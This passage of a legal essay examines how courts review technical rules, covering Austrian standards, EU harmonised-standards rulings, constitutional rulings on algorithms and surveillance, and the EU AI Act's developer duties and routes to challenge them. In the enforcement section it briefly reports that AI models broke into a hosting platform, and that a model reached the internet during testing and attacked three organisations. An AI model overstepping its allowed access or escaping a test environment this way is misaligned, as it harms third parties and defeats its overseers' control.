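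Publication also matters, because the Constitutional Court normally has to annul a whole ordinance if the authority published it unlawfully. Before 2017, other courts could disregard an ordinance that an authority had not published properly. The Constitutional Court changed its position that year, according to a later administrative ruling on Jusline. Now even a badly published ordinance binds everyone until the Constitutional Court annuls it, provided it has reached a minimum of publicity, and a court that doubts its publication has to refer it. A company therefore could not safely ignore a binding technical standard just because it was hard to obtain.

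### Harmonised standards in the EU Court of Justice

The EU relies more on private standards than Austria does. Since 1985 its product laws have often contained only essential requirements, such as safety, and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note on the first major ruling about such standards, describes these bodies as private organisations of experts and business representatives. Companies may ignore the bodies' standards, but then they lose the legal presumption that their products conform to the requirements.

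In 2005 an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, used stone from a quarry company, Irish Asphalt, under the floors of a new building. The stone was so poor that the building cracked, and repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which implemented a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court was unsure about the legal nature of the European standard, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2017). If the standard was merely a private document, the EU court might have no power to interpret it.

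In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a technical standard for stone used in construction was part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference that gave it legal effect. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, so an Irish judge in a contract dispute could still use other evidence to decide whether the stone was good enough.

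Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it narrowly, treating standards as part of EU law only for the purposes of Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets national courts refer questions to the EU court. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, thought the judges had signalled a more active role in both interpreting standards and assessing whether they are lawful. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, likewise expected the ruling to involve the courts more in standardisation.

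On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice returned to the subject in a case about access to documents. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards body that sold them, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It repeated that harmonised standards are part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

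This weakens the narrow reading, since the judges used the same description in a case that had nothing to do with Article 267. The EU court also went further than the Austrian court in one respect, by ordering access to standards that were still formally voluntary, because following them had legal effects. The Austrian court had freed a standard from the institute's monopoly because Tyrol had made it compulsory. The EU court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

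Neither EU ruling settles whether a court can annul a harmonised standard. Under Article 267, the Court of Justice can interpret EU law, but it can rule on the validity only of acts of EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and the European standards organisations are private associations. A challenger could more easily attack the Commission's decision to list a standard in the Official Journal, which is plainly an act of an EU institution. If the challenge succeeded, the standard would remain but would no longer create a presumption of compliance. This remedy would be too broad for a company that objects to one technical requirement, because the listing normally covers the entire standard.

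### Lawyers judging technical questions

Austria's constitution requires every Constitutional Court judge to have a degree in law, or in law and political science, and ten years' experience in a profession that requires such a degree. An engineer without a law degree therefore cannot sit on the court, even when a case is technical. The government must choose its nominees from judges, administrative officials and law professors.

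The judges also work part-time. Bezemek describes the position as secondary to the member's main occupation, such as a law practice or university chair. The full court meets quarterly, and a smaller panel decides the easier cases. One judge prepares each case as reporter, and as of 2012 each member had up to four law clerks. Bezemek values the practical experience members bring from their other work, but thinks the arrangement may cause problems with a caseload of thousands. The same few people would have to handle a long dispute over how to test an AI model alongside all those other cases.

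The court can hear expert witnesses, because the rules of civil procedure apply where the Constitutional Court Act has no rule of its own. It can also decide without an oral hearing, as it did when it dismissed ASFINAG's challenge on the basis of the parties' submissions, the legislative materials and its own earlier decisions. That was reasonable because the outcome depended on the legal status of standards, not on whether any of them was technically sound.

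The German court has used technical experts more visibly in digital cases. Before its 2008 ruling on secret police searches of computers, it obtained written opinions from computer scientists and from a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. Such experts can explain what software can do and what might go wrong with it, but the judges still have to decide whether the police may use it.

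The objection remains that judges, even with expert advice, are the wrong people to assess technical risk. If scientists disagree about the chance of a serious accident, a judge who has heard both sides for a day has no good basis for choosing between them. A mistake can expose the public to harm or stop a useful technology, and voters cannot remove the judges who made it. In 1985, in a case about a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, Germany's Federal Administrative Court cited Kalkar and held that judges may not replace the executive's evaluation of scientific disputes, or the resulting estimate of risk, with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a legal pleading published by an organisation of physicians against nuclear war, quotes a later summary of that decision.

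But the constitutional judges in Kalkar also acknowledged that when parliament uses an open phrase such as "state of science and technology", it leaves officials and, if someone sues, courts to specify what the phrase requires. So although judges may not settle scientific disputes, they still have to decide whether a particular licence met a scientific standard.

Defenders of judicial review answer that a court can examine how an authority reached a technical decision without making that decision itself. The court can check whether the authority followed the required procedure, gave reasons that the evidence supports, and imposed a burden proportionate to its aim. Austrian cases include examples of all three checks.

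A 2002 environmental ordinance restricted fluorinated gases, which contribute to global warming. One provision depended on whether the gases used had a global warming potential below 3,000, meaning that a tonne of gas warms the climate less than 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide would. The Constitutional Court annulled this limit because the ministry had not given the required advance notice of the rule, so the judges did not need to decide whether 3,000 was the right number (decision reproduced by Jusline). They delayed the annulment until the end of 2005.

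Reasons were decisive in a case from the Covid-19 pandemic. In spring 2020 the health minister let many shops reopen only if their customer area did not exceed 400 square metres. In July the court found this limit unlawful, partly because the ministry's file did not record the information on which the minister had based it. The judges did not claim to know how the virus spread in large shops. In the ASFINAG case, which illustrates proportionality, the judges needed no knowledge of motorway construction to weigh the benefit of comparable bids against the freedom to depart from a standard.

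The same method would work for many AI rules. Suppose a ministry ordered developers to give evaluators a copy of a model's weights. A judge who has never tested a model can still ask whether the statute authorises the order and whether the ministry consulted the people it had to consult. The judge can also ask whether the ministry explained in the file why the evaluators could not do their work through an ordinary user interface.

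The method is less reliable when the ministry has prepared its case well. If its file contains a careful expert opinion that access to the weights is essential, and the developer submits an equally careful opinion that it is not, proportionality becomes a technical question, because the judges have to decide whether a milder measure would work equally well. Only someone who understands the evaluations can answer that. The judges must either defer to the ministry or choose between the experts, which the critics think they cannot do.

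Deference is also harder to justify for AI than it was for nuclear power. In Kalkar, the judges deferred because they thought the executive was better equipped to assess the risks. For the most advanced AI models, the developer holds much of the relevant knowledge and may be the party challenging the rule. A court would gain little expertise by deferring to a poorly informed regulator, and relying on the developer's experts instead would make it dependent on a party to the case. Independent court-appointed experts would be more useful here than they were in the dispute over tender documents, but they may be hard to find in such a small field.

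A ruling on procedure or reasons may also change less than the winner hopes, because a ministry that loses over an incomplete file can often issue the same limit again with a better one.

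## Constitutional rulings on algorithms and digital laws, 2018–2026

Since 2018, courts with the sole power to annul statutes have reviewed several laws on algorithms and digital surveillance. The French, Austrian, Slovak and German cases differ in who brought them and how long they took, but the judges worked in similar ways. They read the statute to see what it allowed officials to do, weighed that against a right such as privacy, and looked for missing safeguards. They rarely had to decide how well software worked.

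### Decisions by algorithm alone in France

In May 2018 a group of senators asked France's Constitutional Council for an abstract review of an act that adapted French law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. One article of the act let public authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone.

The senators argued that officials would be giving up their own judgement. They were particularly concerned about self-learning algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply. When this happens, the administration may not know which rule produced a decision, and the public cannot read that rule in advance. The senators saw this as the government handing its rule-making power to software.

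The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the article. The Council reasoned that authorities gave up no rule-making power, because they had to fix the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance. It also relied on safeguards in French law. The authority had to tell people that an algorithm had made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. Anyone could appeal to the administration, which could not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm could not use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions.

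The authority also had to control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had processed their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval could not be the sole basis for a decision. It restricted self-learning systems by interpreting the act, without annulling any part of this article. The only words it struck from the act concerned who could process data on criminal convictions.

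The Council heard no technical experts, according to the decision's list of what it considered, and it did not need any to reach this result. But its reasoning does not settle whether a decision may rest solely on a machine-learning model that engineers have trained once and then frozen. Such a model no longer revises itself, so the restriction on self-revising algorithms would not exclude it. Engineers may still be unable to explain in detail why it reached a particular result, however, and the duty to explain would then probably prevent its use as the sole basis for a decision.

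A later French case involved concrete review of the same subject. An act of 8 March 2018 limited access to the algorithms that universities used to sort applications, and a national student union challenged the restriction in the administrative courts. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) records that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, referred the question in January 2020. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the act in April, on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used algorithms.

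The student union knew that universities were using algorithms. People who receive an automated decision often do not know that it was automated, so they contest the result but not the method. Concrete review depends on someone raising the constitutional question in a case, so abstract review is more valuable for hidden systems.

### Spyware and vehicle data in Austria

In 2018 Austria's parliament passed a "security package" that created three surveillance powers. The police could secretly record every passing vehicle and its driver, and keep the data for up to two weeks. They could also obtain images from the cameras that measure average speed on a stretch of road. From 1 April 2020, investigators would have been able to read encrypted messages by installing hidden software, known in Austria as the *Bundestrojaner* (federal Trojan), on a computer system.

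Opposition politicians challenged the package, according to *Kfz-Kennzeichenerfassung und „Bundestrojaner“ verfassungswidrig* (2019), a press release from Austria's Constitutional Court (VfGH). Social Democrats and members of the liberal party NEOS in the Nationalrat applied together, and Social Democrats in the Bundesrat challenged the spyware power separately. The two groups had 61 and 21 members, the minimum for one third of each chamber. The review was abstract, so the applicants did not have to show that the police had watched them.

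Under the 1920 rules, neither group could have applied, but Vienna could have, because it is a Land and the package consisted of federal statutes. The Social Democrats governed Vienna in 2019, so the case might have reached the court anyway.

In June 2019 the VfGH (2019) rejected the Bundesrat members' first application because it challenged the instructions for amending the code of criminal procedure instead of the amended code. They applied again and won in December. A general election in September had changed the membership of the Nationalrat, but the court still decided the application that Nationalrat members had filed before it.

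The judges found the recording of vehicles disproportionate. It affected almost exclusively people who had given the police no reason to record them, and the police could use it to pursue even the most minor deliberate property crimes. The images could reveal where people went and with whom. The court thought this might create a "feeling of surveillance" and affect how freely people joined assemblies or expressed opinions. It objected to the transfer of speed-camera data on similar grounds.

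The VfGH (2019) struck down the spyware power partly because it covered too many offences, including serious thefts planned by a criminal organisation. It also found the supervision too weak. A judge had to approve each operation beforehand, but the VfGH also required a court or an equally independent body, with the necessary technical equipment and staff, to supervise it effectively while the software was running. The act gave a legal protection officer access to the files but did not ensure that the officer could actually check the surveillance.

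At a public hearing in June 2019, each side brought an expert. The applicants argued that no software could monitor only messages in transit, because it would need broad access to the device, for instance to deceive antivirus programs, and could then search stored files too. The government replied that suitable software was feasible and that the authorities had almost two years to obtain it. The court's reasons for annulling the power would apply even if the government was right, because the list of offences and the weak supervision would still have been unconstitutional.

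To install the spyware, the state would have to rely on flaws in common software that criminals could also exploit. An account of the case by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes these risks as the focus of the Austrian debate. The applicants argued that the state has a duty to protect private communication from such dangers, but the court did not rule on this because it had already found other violations.

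Before 2018, the police could already compare number plates with a wanted list, but had to delete the data immediately. When the court annulled the 2018 changes, it ordered that earlier provisions would not come back into force, so the police lost this milder power as well. Parliament was left to decide whether they should get any such power again. Kelsen had wanted the court to be able to choose whether earlier provisions returned after an annulment.

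The political dispute continued after the ruling. In a later debate in the Austrian Parliament, a member complained that a new spyware plan would allow surveillance without prior suspicion, and accused two colleagues of not having read the 2019 judgment to the end. In July 2025 parliament again authorised the monitoring of messaging services, this time by the domestic intelligence service. The Social Democrats and most NEOS members, whose parties had brought the 2019 case, voted for it as part of the governing coalition. No constitutional ruling on the new law appears to have been published yet.

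That reversal shows a limit of relying on a parliamentary minority to request review. Whether a case reaches the court depends on which parties are in opposition, and parties that enter government may accept a measure they once challenged in court. The Freedom Party and the Greens, which opposed the 2025 law, together hold more than a third of the Nationalrat's seats, but they would have to cooperate to bring a challenge.

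### Tax-risk scores in Slovakia

Slovakia's Constitutional Court reviewed a less visible use of algorithms. A 2018 reform required shops to connect their cash registers to the tax authority, which received data on each receipt almost immediately. The authority could use the data to automatically estimate which businesses were likely to break tax rules. Members of parliament challenged the system in 2019, so the review was again abstract.

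In a ruling published in December 2021, the court accepted that the state could collect receipt data to fight tax evasion. It objected to collecting data that could identify individual buyers and to automated risk assessment without adequate safeguards. People had to be able to learn that such a system existed and how it affected them, and to defend themselves against its errors. The judges also required independent supervision of the whole system, because a single taxpayer cannot detect a pattern of mistakes or discrimination across thousands of scores.

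Slovakia's constitutional court could see from the text of the statute that it lacked the necessary safeguards, so it did not have to establish how accurate the scores were. Under Slovakia's constitution, provisions lose effect as soon as the court publishes such a ruling, and become invalid after six months if parliament does not correct them. In Austria, by contrast, a delayed annulment leaves the defective statute in effect until the deadline.

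### Police data analysis in Germany

German police hold information in many separate databases. Analysis software can search them together and show connections between people, places and events. Bäuerle (2026) reports in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, and then created a legal basis for it in 2018. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019.

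Private individuals challenged both laws through constitutional complaints. They did not have to wait for a police decision, because people affected by the analysis do not know it is happening. Under the Austrian rules of 1920, only the federal government could have asked the court to annul these Land laws, and a government that wants similar software for its own police has little reason to ask.

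On 16 February 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision on automated police data analysis void and Hesse's incompatible with the constitution. The judges accepted that the police may analyse existing data automatically, but held that the analysis interferes with privacy separately from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about a person from data that reveal little on their own. The more data the police may include and the more freely the software may search them, the stronger the reason they need. Both laws permitted far-reaching analysis without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger.

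The court therefore needed to understand what such software could do. Because the laws set few limits, it considered possible uses as well as the programs the police already had. The judges warned that self-learning systems could generate their own patterns of suspicion, which officials might be unable to trace. They also mentioned that software from private companies or foreign states could allow hidden manipulation or access to data. These warnings apply to the police as customers and place no direct duty on the companies.

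The two remedies differed because Hesse's police used their platform thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's police had not yet started using one. Hesse could keep using its platform until it passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only under stricter conditions set by the court. The judges went beyond the role of a negative legislator because they temporarily replaced part of the defective rule.

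### The German legislatures' response

The 2023 judgment led to more laws on police data analysis. Hesse and Hamburg revised their provisions, and Bäuerle describes a wave of legislation at the federal level and in other Länder. He notes that the court had reviewed the information powers of security agencies in nearly three dozen earlier decisions without rejecting any tool entirely. Legislatures could therefore treat the judgment as guidance on how to permit the analysis.

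Legislatures did not necessarily follow the court's guidance closely. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the court had explained in detail how a law could make the analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting the databases it covers. They find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of these options. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the merging of data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, which the police do before any analysis begins. Botta considers the lack of time limits and thresholds for storing this data enough to make the powers unconstitutional.

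The federal government wants similar powers. Bills would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, and Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises them for leaving questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. A draft on criminal investigations would also allow biometric searches. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) objects to the draft's low thresholds and the lack of prior approval by a judge, and argues that the software increasingly helps to determine which patterns count as suspicious.

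These are critics' assessments, and the court may not share them. Pfeffer (2026) considers many of the constitutional limits still open in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, and says police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act. Two of the new German laws already face constitutional complaints, according to Bäuerle, so the court will have a chance to clarify its requirements.

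Germany's 2023 judgment removed or restricted two provisions, but each new law needs its own challenge. In a federation, a developer or citizens' group could therefore win against one Land's AI rule and then face much the same rule in another.

### The French social media ban as a test of speed

The French parliament adopted a ban on social media for children under 15 on 21 July 2026. Left-wing deputies challenged it on 23 July, and a second group led by the Socialists followed a day later. The government submitted its defence on 5 August, and the Constitutional Council published its ruling on 14 August. The French government (2026) explained in its defence that the ban was due to apply from 1 September, and to existing accounts from 1 January 2027.

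The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) accepted that protecting children could justify restricting their access to social networks. But the ban covered almost any platform on which users could connect, share content and discover other users. It exempted online encyclopedias and some educational services, but not services such as hobby forums or many online games. Parliament had therefore banned services whose risks to children nobody had established. The act also did not let parents lift the ban for their own child.

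The Council also found that the act failed to protect privacy because it set no conditions for age checks. Excluding children under 15 requires checking everyone's age, so adults would also have had to prove theirs. The need to check everyone was the main technical fact in the case, and the Council could infer it from the ban without testing any age-verification system.

The ruling was fast, but its outcome was fairly easy to predict. A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, had warned that a flat ban risked being unconstitutional. Meineck (2026), in *Was der Stopp des französischen Social-Media-Verbots bedeutet*, quotes the French law professor Brunessen Bertrand, who called the decision largely foreseeable. A dispute over whether a particular AI model is dangerous might take longer than three weeks to decide.

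Two of the nine members who decided the case, Philippe Bas and François Pillet, had signed the 2018 challenge to the data protection act as senators. Kelsen's advice to exclude legislators from the court would not have barred them, because both had left parliament. Their experience may help the Council understand legislation, but it also shows how close constitutional review can be to politics.

After the ruling, President Emmanuel Macron asked the prime minister to prepare a new version. Cirhigiri and Witting (2026), in *France’s Constitutional Council Ruling Tests the Limits of Social Media Bans*, report that the government is aiming for spring 2027. They also describe a problem the Council did not address. The government had argued that the EU's Digital Services Act already governed age checks, so France had no power to add its own safeguards. If that is right, the French parliament cannot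 simply write the rules the Council found missing. Parliament may need much longer to resolve this conflict than the few weeks the Council took to block the unconstitutional ban.

### How long the courts took

| Law | Adopted | Kind of review | Ruling | Time from adoption to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French social media ban | 21 July 2026 | Abstract, before promulgation | 14 August 2026 | 24 days |
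| French data protection act | 14 May 2018 | Abstract, before promulgation | 12 June 2018 | 29 days |
| Austrian security package | Spring 2018 | Abstract | 11 December 2019 | About 19 months |
| French act on university admissions | 8 March 2018 (date of the act) | Concrete | 3 April 2020 | About 25 months |
| Slovak tax-risk scoring | Late 2018 | Abstract | December 2021 | About 3 years |
| Hamburg police data analysis | 2019 | Individual application | 16 February 2023 | More than 3 years |
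| Hesse police data analysis | 2018 | Individual application | 16 February 2023 | More than 4 years |

The two fastest rulings came from France, where the constitution normally gives the Constitutional Council one month to review an act before promulgation. Austria's 1920 constitution set no such deadline for its constitutional court.

The table also includes time before the cases reached the courts. The Austrian applications were filed in 2019 against laws from 2018, so the court itself took less than a year. In the university case, the French Council ruled 11 weeks after the referral, and most of the delay came earlier. The German court had less excuse, since it received the complaint against Hesse's law in 2019.

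The date a power takes effect can matter more to the people affected than the length of the proceedings. Austria's parliament had given the authorities a long period to prepare for using spyware, so the court was able to annul the power 16 weeks before investigators could have used it. Hesse's police had used their platform for years before the ruling. An AI law with a similarly long preparation period would give a constitutional court time to rule before developers had to spend heavily on compliance.

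The EU amended its AI Act in less than a year. If a court like Germany's took three years to rule on a dispute over AI rules, a legislature could rewrite the disputed duty well before the ruling. The judges might then have to decide on a rule that no longer applied, or the challengers might have to start again.

Early review also has a drawback. The French Council has to judge an act before anyone has applied it, so it cannot know how officials will use an algorithm or which errors will occur. Once the Council has declared a provision constitutional, litigants normally cannot challenge it through concrete review unless circumstances have changed. A major advance in technology might count as such a change, but a litigant would first have to convince a court that it does. For AI, a quick abstract review combined with a broad right to challenge the law later would be more useful than either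 procedure alone.

### From the state's own technology to duties on developers

Most of these laws gave powers to public authorities. This made annulment an effective remedy, because the police need a legal basis to search data or install spyware and have to stop if they lose it. A private developer needs no such authorisation to build a model. If a court annuls a duty to test the model, the developer can stop testing.

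The legal standards also differ. The Austrian and German courts required serious reasons and independent supervision for secret surveillance because it affects many people who cannot defend themselves. A developer challenging a testing duty would mainly invoke property rights or the freedom to do business. The Austrian court applied a much less strict proportionality test when it upheld ASFINAG's duty to use technical guidelines. The surveillance cases therefore give developers little reason to expect to win.

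Some rulings affect developers indirectly. In 2018 the French Council held that an authority cannot base a decision on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret. A supplier that insists on secrecy may therefore lose public customers for such decisions. The Austrian requirement that supervisors have technical equipment and staff could influence what police forces demand from suppliers. But neither ruling sets requirements that a company must meet before it sells the same system to a bank or an employer.

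The French cases come closest to involving a duty on companies. The 2018 act let the data protection authority fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of their turnover. The senators argued that such high fines required stronger procedural guarantees, but the Council upheld the fines. The 2026 ban would have taken millions of young users from social networks. The deputies won their challenge by invoking the rights of children and of users in general, and this benefited companies, which could not have brought the challenge themselves.

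South Korea could provide a more direct test. Its general AI law took effect in January 2026, and private persons can challenge statutes before its specialised constitutional court. No ruling on the AI law appears to have been published yet. So far, these courts' rulings have dealt much more with governments that use algorithms than with companies that build them.

National constitutional courts in the EU face a further restriction, which the French Council set out in 2018. The Council does not review national provisions that merely carry out precise and unconditional EU rules, unless they affect a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. It also cannot ask the EU Court of Justice for a ruling when reviewing a law before promulgation, because its deadline is too short. The Austrian judges could annul the spyware power because the EU terrorism directive, which the government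 had cited in its support, left member states enough room to respect their constitutions. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models leave much less room, because they apply directly to developers.

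## The EU AI Act and the courts that can annul it, 2024–2026

The main AI law that applies in Austria is the AI Act, an EU regulation. It also binds developers based outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Austria's Constitutional Court cannot annul any part of the Act, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has that power.

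The Court of Justice of the European Union consists of two courts. The General Court is the first to hear actions by companies and citizens. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court, questions from national courts, and governments' challenges to EU legislation.

### Why an Austrian court cannot annul the Act

In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice held that a national statute cannot override Community law, now called EU law. In 1970 it extended this precedence to national constitutions. Without it, a common rule would mean something different in each member state.

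The Court of Justice ruled in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that national courts cannot declare an EU act invalid. The precedence of EU law alone would not stop them, because they could find the act invalid under EU law itself. National courts may find an EU act valid, but if they think it is invalid, they must refer the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Kelsen had centralised review in Austria for much the same reason, to prevent courts from contradicting each other about the same law.

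EU membership has also weakened the Constitutional Court's monopoly within Austria. Any Austrian judge must refuse to apply an Austrian statute that conflicts with EU law, so in this respect Austria now has diffuse review. A district judge who thinks a statute unconstitutional still has to refer it to the Constitutional Court, but if the statute contradicts the AI Act, the judge can set it aside without a referral. The Constitutional Court regained some of its role in 2012, when it decided to use the rights in the EU Charter as standards for reviewing Austrian law that falls within the scope of EU law.

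Some national courts do not accept every ruling of the EU Court of Justice as final. In May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the EU court had exceeded its powers by approving a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. It did not annul the programme, but threatened to stop Germany's central bank from taking part. A similar ruling on the AI Act could disrupt enforcement in one country, but the Act would remain in force everywhere else.

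### The data retention case

National constitutional courts can still help to invalidate an EU law. A 2006 EU directive required member states to make telephone and internet companies store records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. Member states carry out directives through national legislation, and Austria's storage duty took effect in April 2012.

The government of Carinthia challenged the Austrian provisions in the Constitutional Court, a right the Länder have had since 1920. More than 11,000 people also filed individual applications. The judges doubted that the storage duty respected privacy, but Austria had to carry out the directive. In November 2012 they suspended the case and asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. An Irish court had already asked a similar question.

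On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice declared the Data Retention Directive invalid. The directive required companies to store data on practically everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime, and did not require officials to get approval from a court or independent body before using the data. Austria was then free to drop the storage duty. On 27 June 2014 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the Austrian provisions for violating rights in the country's own constitution, and it refused to delay the annulment.

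Ireland had brought a timely direct action for annulment against the same directive in 2006, and lost in 2009. Its government had argued only that the directive rested on the wrong treaty article, so the judges did not consider privacy. The court invalidated the directive five years later on grounds Ireland had not raised.

If Austria's Constitutional Court referred a question about the AI Act to the Court of Justice, it would normally have no national implementing law to annul afterwards, because an EU regulation applies without national legislation. But making the referral would be harder. The judges can refer a question only if it matters to a case before them, and a developer's duties under the Act do not depend on any Austrian statute that somebody could challenge.

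Austria's Constitutional Court can still review the national rules that accompany the Act. Member states set the penalties for many breaches. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also allows them to write their own frameworks for testing certain high-risk products in real conditions. The court could annul an Austrian statute on either subject wherever EU law left Austria a choice.

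### What the Act requires of model developers

The amendment did not change the duties of developers of general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains these duties for all such developers:

- They must document how they trained and tested the model, with the evaluation results, and give the documentation to the authorities on request.
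- They must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

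The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, according to the copy of Article 55 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

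The amendment did add a ban that affects some of the same companies. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. Parliament and the Council apparently expected constitutional objections, because they argued at length in the amendment's preamble that the ban is a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

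### Enforcement and the planned investigations

The Commission can request documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and demand changes or the model's withdrawal. It can fine developers who break the rules intentionally or negligently. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of this work.

Under its procedural rules of July 2026, the European Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The period is suspended while the EU court is considering the decision. A developer's written reply to preliminary findings may not exceed 50 pages, although evidence can go in annexes. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must be independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous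 12 months.

The first investigations may open soon. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

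Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the models involved had not yet been released, this wording favours the companies. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Commission's case would be easier if a company was doing further tests on a model it had already put on the market.

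This is a dispute about what the Act means, so the companies could win it without the court annulling anything. They would probably have to wait for a decision they can challenge, such as a fine or an order to keep a model off the market. The EU court treats the opening of an investigation as a preparatory step, which companies normally cannot challenge.

### Who can challenge each layer, and by when

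Article 263 of the treaty allows a direct action for annulment. An applicant can argue that the institution lacked the power to adopt the act, broke an essential procedural rule, violated the treaties or other higher law, or misused its powers. The Charter counts as higher law, so these grounds include violations of fundamental rights.

Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge an act without showing that it affects them, and a national government can sue even if it voted for the law. Regional governments do not have this privilege. The EU court treats an Austrian Land like any other legal person, so Carinthia could not have used the privilege against the data retention directive.

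Companies and citizens can challenge any decision addressed to them, but to challenge a legislative act such as the AI Act, they must show that it concerns them directly and individually. The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann* (1963), in which a German importer of clementines contested a decision on customs duties. The court held that the decision affected the firm only as an importer, a trade anyone could take up at any time. Anyone with enough money can likewise train a large AI model, so a developer would probably fail the test even though the systemic-risk duties bind only a handful of companies.

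People who want stricter rules have even less chance of getting the Act annulled. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected an action by families who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The families said that climate change affected each of them differently, but the judges did not accept that this distinguished them individually. A complaint about systemic risk from AI would meet the same objection.

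All applicants have two months to seek annulment. The period starts with publication for general rules and with notification for a decision addressed to one company. The courts' procedural rules add 14 days for acts published in the Official Journal and a further ten days in every case.

| What the challenger attacks | Who can sue directly | Where | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and its 2026 amendment | Governments and EU institutions; others only if directly and individually concerned | Court of Justice; General Court for private parties | Expired in October 2024 for the Act and October 2026 for the amendment |
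| Commission implementing act | Governments and EU institutions; others if directly concerned and no further measure is needed | General Court; Court of Justice if an EU institution sues | Two months from publication; expired in October 2026 for the procedural rules |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody can clearly attack the standard itself; the Commission's decision to list it is a possible target, under the same conditions as an implementing act | Usually the General Court | Two months from the listing |
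| Code of practice | Probably nobody | None | None |
| Fine on one developer | The developer | General Court, then an appeal on points of law | Two months from notification |

The dates in the first row show a serious weakness of direct challenges. Governments had to decide whether to sue before anyone had applied the rules, as in French review before promulgation. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, about ten months after the time for a direct challenge had run out. The ban on sexual deepfake systems took effect more than six weeks after the deadline for challenging it.

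Developers will also find it hard to challenge the Commission's procedural rules directly, because the Commission has to adopt a separate decision before it can demand access to a model. The developer can challenge that decision but normally has to obey it in the meantime, because suing does not suspend an EU act unless a judge orders the suspension.

The code of practice is the hardest to challenge, because it is voluntary and the Commission did not write it. According to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate. A challenger would have to argue that this assessment was more than an opinion, since Article 263 excludes opinions from review.

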